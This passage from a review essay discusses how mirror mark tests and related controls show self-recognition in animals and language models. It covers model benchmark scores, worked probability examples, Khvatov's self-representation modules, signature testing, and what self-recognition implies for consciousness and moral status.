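| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
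|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an object is visible directly, in a reflection or both | 37% | 31% | 92% | 12% |
| Match a reflected object to the real one, or the reverse | 48% | 43% | 91% | 15% |
| Work out real positions from reflections | 17% | 18% | 85% | 4% |

These models have some mirror correspondence, but it is poor. Steering a hand also requires telling left from right, which models may find hard too. In *MirrorQA*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which of a person's eyes was open in a photograph with no mirror. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right at most 61 percent of the time and GPT-5 at most 52 percent, compared with 99 percent for people and 42 percent for guessing. Models could therefore fail *MirrorBench* for several reasons unrelated to self-recognition. Neither mirror benchmark seems to have results yet for the strongest current models, which may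 interpret mirrors much better.

For agents that fail, the most useful control would be to ask the colour of another object visible only in the mirror, such as a box on a shelf behind them. An agent that could answer this but could not work out its own colour would show the same dissociation as macaques that use mirrors to find food but do not recognise themselves.

To test whether an agent that passes can discover which image is its own, experimenters would have to make the rule about mirrors useless. They could replace the mirror with a screen that shows every robot in the room as a coloured dot, without explaining what the dots are, and let the model keep its earlier images. The model could not work out from anything it had read which dot was its own, so it would have to move and see which dot moved with it. If it then went to the cube of that colour, it would have used contingency detection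 to identify itself. In the existing experiments, models can identify themselves mostly from the instructions and common knowledge about mirrors. These experiments show that some models can take information about their own bodies from a reflection and act on it, which is more than simple self-recognition, but they do not show that a model can discover that the reflection is its own.

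## How to find out which component a test measures

A mark test ends in a single result, although the subject has to do several things to get there. Suppose that every animal in an imaginary group can identify itself in a mirror. When the animals look in the mirror, 80 percent of them notice the mark, half of those care about it, and 75 percent of those that care can reach it. The pass rate is then

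1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.30

All of the animals in this group can recognise themselves, but someone who knows only that 30 percent passed might conclude that most of them cannot. In a second imaginary group, only 30 percent of the animals can recognise themselves, but every animal notices the mark, cares about it and can reach it. This group also has a pass rate of 30 percent, so testing more animals would not distinguish the two groups.

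A mark that the animals can see without a mirror would reveal the difference between the two groups, which both pass the mirror test at a rate of 30 percent. If all the animals notice this mark, 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent of the first group and all of the second group touch it. Dividing the pass rate with the mirror by the rate without it removes the effects of motivation and reach, which gives 0.30/0.375 = 80 percent for the first group and 30 percent for the second.

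The 80 percent is the share of animals that both identify themselves and notice the mark in the mirror, so it still doesn't measure self-identification alone. To separate the two, experimenters could teach the animals to respond to a mark on a box, then show them a marked box visible only in the mirror. If 80 percent responded, trouble noticing marks in mirrors could explain the whole shortfall.

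The division also assumes that the animals care equally about both marks and can reach them equally easily. For Ahmad and colleagues' wild baboons, the ratio of touches on the face or ear (with a mirror) to touches on a hand or foot was about 1 percent. Even if the baboons were half as likely to reach for a spot on the ear as for one on a hand or foot, correcting for this would raise the ratio to only about 2 percent. Motivation and reach therefore cannot explain the failure, though too little experience with mirrors still could.

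The dolphin study *Through the looking glass* shows how researchers can separate some of these steps. Dolphins cannot reach for a mark, so the researchers measured which side of the head each of four dolphins turned towards the mirror. Three tended to swim anticlockwise, which exposed the right eye, but this preference reversed when the visible mark was around the left eye. One dolphin turned its marked side towards the surface of the water, which also reflects, instead of using the mirror to inspect its marks. To check whether dolphins just like looking at yellow marks, the researchers observed two of them while a marked companion swam behind a net. The two did not look at the companion for longer when its mark was visible than when it was transparent.

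### The case for one strict criterion

If researchers can blame any failure on motivation, eyesight or reach, they never have to accept that an animal lacks self-recognition. They can also relax the criterion until the animal passes. *Through the looking glass* acknowledges that simplified mark tests have led to claims of self-recognition in a much wider range of species. A single strict criterion prevents this, because everyone knows in advance what counts as a pass. *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) holds that researchers can "conclusively" attribute mirror self-recognition to an individual that passes the mark test.

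An experiment with Clark's nutcrackers, birds that hide food, shows why a critic might want such a rule. In *Graded Mirror Self-Recognition by Clark's Nutcrackers*, Clary and Kelly (2016) object that a pass/fail test assumes that self-recognition is all or nothing. Their birds hid less food in front of a clear mirror, as they do when another nutcracker might steal it, but not in front of a blurry one. Clary and Kelly infer that the birds recognised themselves more readily in the blurry mirror. But the blurry image may not have looked enough like another nutcracker to make them hide less. This cannot explain why most of the birds also directed more actions at a mark on their bodies when the mirror was blurry, though the clear reflection might have distracted them from the mark.

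A second imaginary example shows how much protection a strict criterion gives. Say that an animal has a 30 percent chance of being able to recognise itself. Animals with the ability pass half the time, and animals without it pass 5 percent of the time. Among 1,000 such animals, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can recognise itself | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Cannot recognise itself | 35 | 665 | 700 |
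| All animals | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

An animal that passes has an 81 percent chance (150/185) of having the ability, while one that fails still has an 18 percent chance (150/815), not much less than the original 30 percent.

Suppose the researchers also count odd movements in front of the mirror as a pass, so that 80 percent of the animals with the ability pass but so do 40 percent of those without it. A pass then raises the probability to only 46 percent. Defenders of a strict criterion are therefore right that it makes a pass stronger evidence, provided that the controls keep accidental passes rare. If 20 percent of the animals without the ability passed the original test, a pass on it would raise the probability to just 52 percent. *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* (Soler, Pérez-Contreras and Peralta-Sánchez, 2014) repeated the design that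 magpies had passed and raised doubts about using stickers as marks. A bird that can feel the sticker may touch it without recognising itself, and a strict rule that counts only touches would still record a pass.

A strict criterion does not make a failure more informative, and repeating the test may not help either. Five independent failures would reduce the probability that an animal has the ability to below 2 percent, but an animal that does not care about dye in one test will probably not care in the next, so its failures are not independent. Removing a reason for failing is more effective. If 95 percent of the animals that have the ability passed when given a more interesting mark, as wrasse seem to do with brown marks, a single failure would reduce the probability to about 2 percent.

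The reason for failing a test is not always obvious. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, describe a task in which apes use a tool to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. The apes learned much faster once they could pull the food towards them instead of pushing it away. In *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, the size of the arena and the opacity of the material affected how well the fish did.

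Bastos and Taylor see no easy way to make comparisons between species fair. An identical task may mean different things to two species, but adapting the task to each species makes the results harder to compare. Comparing the same animals under different conditions avoids much of this problem, because the species' peculiarities stay the same.

### Khvatov's modules

Khvatov proposes a framework for deciding what a test of self-representation measures and how good the evidence is. He distinguishes three levels, which he does not regard as an evolutionary ladder:

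1. Implicit bodily self-representation guides an animal's movements as it makes them, for example when it keeps its balance.
2. Minimal self-related awareness lets an animal take its body or actions into account before it commits itself, for example when it refuses to enter a gap that is too small for it.
3. Reflective self-representation lets an individual think about itself, describe itself and judge itself. Khvatov thinks that research on other species can usually find only precursors of this.

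His framework is mainly about the second level, which he divides into five candidate modules. Each module has its own question and its own simpler explanations that experimenters must rule out.

| Candidate module | Question | Strong evidence | A simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body size | Can my body fit through this space? | First attempts depend on the individual's own size, even with new openings | A preference for the largest opening |
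| Body weight | Will this support me, or is my body in the way? | The animal moves or chooses another support before it fails | A reaction to resistance |
| Agency | Did my action cause this? | Behaviour changes when the experimenter breaks the link between action and effect | Learning which actions bring rewards |
| Appearance | Is this visible body mine, and has it changed? | The animal uses a mirror to act on a mark it cannot feel or smell | Irritation from the mark, or training |
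| Own signals | Is this smell, sound or trace mine? | The animal responds differently to its own altered signal than to another's | Novelty or familiarity |

Khvatov grades the evidence as only suggestive if the behaviour fits but the experimenters have not ruled out simpler explanations. He also looks for a difference between *epistemic* actions, which gather information, and *pragmatic* actions, which carry out a choice. When a dog sniffs at several gaps in a fence before entering one, the sniffing is epistemic and the entering is pragmatic.

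Khvatov counts training among the things that weaken evidence. This is reasonable when animals are trained in the behaviour being tested, as when Chang's macaques practised touching spots on their faces. But training can also remove a performance demand. If an animal has learned to care about marks on its hands, the result is more informative when it ignores one on its face.

### Are the modules real?

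Khvatov calls the modules provisional and their independence a working hypothesis. He defines each one by a property of the animal and a problem that involves it, rather than by a known mechanism. He is also unsure how finely to divide them. Recognition of one's own signals, for example, may turn out to be several modules, one for each sense.

He says a single general ability would be a better explanation than his model if animals that did well on one module's tests also did well on all the others. It would also count against the model if tests of the same module gave conflicting results or if the predicted dissociations did not recur.

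One could check this by giving many dogs two tests of body size, one in the light and one in the dark, and two tests of body weight that require different movements. Correlations of 0.6 between tests of the same module and 0.1 between tests of different modules would suggest that the modules are separate, but correlations of about 0.4 between all the tests would not. The tests would have to be hard enough for some dogs to do better than others. Most existing evidence compares species that took different tests, so it cannot show whether the modules are separate.

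Even if the modules are real, they may be too broad to explain the results of mirror tests. Khvatov's appearance module includes mirror correspondence, knowledge of one's appearance and self-identification. It also draws on contingency detection, which overlaps with his agency module. An animal that gets a low grade for appearance could therefore lack any of these. His profile is better than a single verdict on self-awareness, but the mark test is one entry in it and is still as hard to interpret.

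### Testing for characteristic errors

Subjects that solve a task in different ways may also fail in different ways. Bastos and Taylor recommend comparing the biases, errors and limits of species that do equally well on a task. Alex Taylor and his colleagues have developed this idea into *signature testing*, in which researchers look for patterns that a particular way of solving the task should produce.

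Success on a test can mislead researchers about what an animal has learned. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from the 1960s in which chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to pick it out from several. They were right more than 90 percent of the time, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose. *Position* also describes pigeons that memorised the answers when an experiment used 24 pictures, but learned the general rule when it used up to 768. An experimenter who always marks the same spot on an animal's face might likewise teach the animal a habit.

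Applied to self-recognition, the approach would look for errors such as these:

| What the subject relies on | Error to look for |
|---|---|
| Contingency detection | It fails when the image lags behind, and accepts a stranger that copies its movements |
| Knowledge of its appearance | It fails after a secret change to how it looks, and accepts a look-alike |
| A rule about marks | It touches its own face when it sees a marked companion |
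| The quality heuristic, in a language model | It claims another author's better text |

The experiments with photographs already count against the idea that wrasse that have used a mirror follow a simple rule about marks, and against the idea that they still need movement. The obvious next test would be a look-alike.

Errors can rule out one explanation and still leave several others. New Caledonian crows sometimes drop stones into a tube, which collapses a platform and releases food. *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* found that the crows ignore the weight of the objects they drop, which counts against their understanding how the stones push the platform down. But they might be trying to use the stone as a tool and letting go when it is too short, or they might have learned that contact with the platform brings food.

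Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, doubts that signature testing can fully overcome the problem that different processes may produce the same behaviour. His doubt is reasonable, because errors are also behaviour, and a sceptic can always propose another process that would produce the same ones. But the proposal becomes less plausible with each additional pattern it has to explain. Razavi also doubts that other researchers have overlooked these problems. Heyes, for example, had already asked in 1995 whether chimpanzees touched their marked features more than their unmarked ones.

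### Applying these methods to language models

Rane and colleagues argue that people who test language models should adopt five principles from research on animals:

1. Design controls as an opponent would, with the aim of finding another explanation for success.
2. Vary the materials, to check that success does not depend on particular ones.
3. Study how the subject fails, as well as how often.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
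5. Give the subject a task it can engage with, and note its limitations.

For the fourth principle, they borrow a convention from biologists, who call a behaviour "functional" teaching if it looks like teaching but nobody knows whether the animal represents what its pupil knows. A model that picks out its own text could similarly be said to have "functional" self-recognition until someone discovers how it does so. Ziliotto and colleagues' removal of the mirror follows the first principle. Bai and colleagues' authorship test does not meet the fifth, because a model could fail it by not knowing its own name.

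Rane and colleagues tried out their principles on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now well behind the best. They tested whether it could infer that A is bigger than C after learning that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. It was always right on the simplest questions. With lists of animals, its accuracy was 97 percent when the stated order matched their real sizes and 78 percent when it contradicted them. In a version without words for "bigger", the model had to learn from feedback which of two neutral words was correct, and then choose between words it had not seen together. Its accuracy fell to 40 percent, roughly chance.

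They conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability to make such inferences. This goes too far by their own standards, because the last task also required the model to work out from 60 rounds of feedback that the words had an order. The model might have been able to make the inference without realising that the task called for one. The researchers could have tested this by telling it after the training that the words formed a ranking.

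Another recommendation is to follow Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should not explain behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. The rule is harder to apply to language models, because what is simple for an animal may not be simple for a model. A model has probably read about the mark test, so remembering a description of it is a simple explanation for the model's behaviour, though it could not explain a wrasse's.

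Some people reject such comparisons altogether because language models differ too much from anything alive. Rane and colleagues reply that methods from animal research already work for extremely diverse species. This is a fair answer for controls, which depend more on logic than on biology, but it is less convincing for particular tests such as the mark test, which requires a body.

One test is rarely enough for animals or models. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) argues that a single result may depend on quirks of the task, and that agreement between different kinds of test is more convincing. But the tests must not share a weakness. Laine's pairs of texts and the "who" sub-task in *AwarenessBench* do, because a model can pass both just by spotting AI writing.

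Experimenters can also measure the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, which they cannot do with a chimpanzee. If a model always denies authorship but gives "yes" a higher probability for its own texts than for other texts, it can tell the two apart, and its denials only reflect a bias towards answering "no".

### From self-recognition to consciousness and moral status

Even a test that isolated self-identification would not show that the subject has experiences. Kohda and colleagues suggest that wrasse have "private self-awareness", which they associate with mental states, because the fish seem to compare what they see with a mental image of their own face. But the Nao robot also learned to predict the image of its own face, which is no reason to think it experienced anything.

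Some researchers have looked for signs of consciousness more directly. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes an experiment in which two carrion crows learned to report whether they had seen a very faint stimulus. The crows found out how to respond only after a short delay, so they could not prepare a particular movement. Sometimes they missed the stimulus or reported one that was not there. According to *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals*, many neurons in a part of the crow's brain comparable to the prefrontal cortex first signalled whether the stimulus was present after about 225 milliseconds. Between about 380 and 1,000 milliseconds, their activity matched whether the crow went on to respond.

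In *The conscious crow*, Güntürkün (2021) takes this to mean that birds' brains can produce consciousness in ways similar to primates' brains. *Neuroscience of animal consciousness* objects that the crows only decided how to respond, so their neurons may reflect that decision and not an experience of the stimulus. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to the mark test, since touching a mark is also a response that might occur without experience.

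If the neural markers do indicate conscious perception, animals can have it without recognising themselves in a mirror. In the studies that Baciadonna and colleagues review, carrion crows showed no significant interest in marks on their bodies. Untrained macaques normally fail the mark test, and Gallup and Anderson dispute the reported passes by trained macaques. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* similarly reports physiological evidence that birds have conscious perception, but less clear evidence that they are self-aware.

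The main theories of consciousness also give little reason to expect consciousness and self-recognition to go together. *Conscious birds* describes two that don't require an animal to recognise itself. In one, consciousness requires signals to travel back and forth along the sensory pathways. In the other, it depends on how much information a system generates beyond what its parts generate separately.

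Many philosophers hold that an animal matters morally if it can suffer, whether or not it has any component of self-recognition. Others think that a being has a stronger interest in staying alive if it sees itself as continuing through time. Self-representation could then affect how much is at stake for the animal, but tests of whether it remembers its own past or plans for its own future would be more relevant than the mark test. On either view, it would be a mistake to deny an animal moral concern because it failed a mark test, since a failure may show only that it did not care about the mark.
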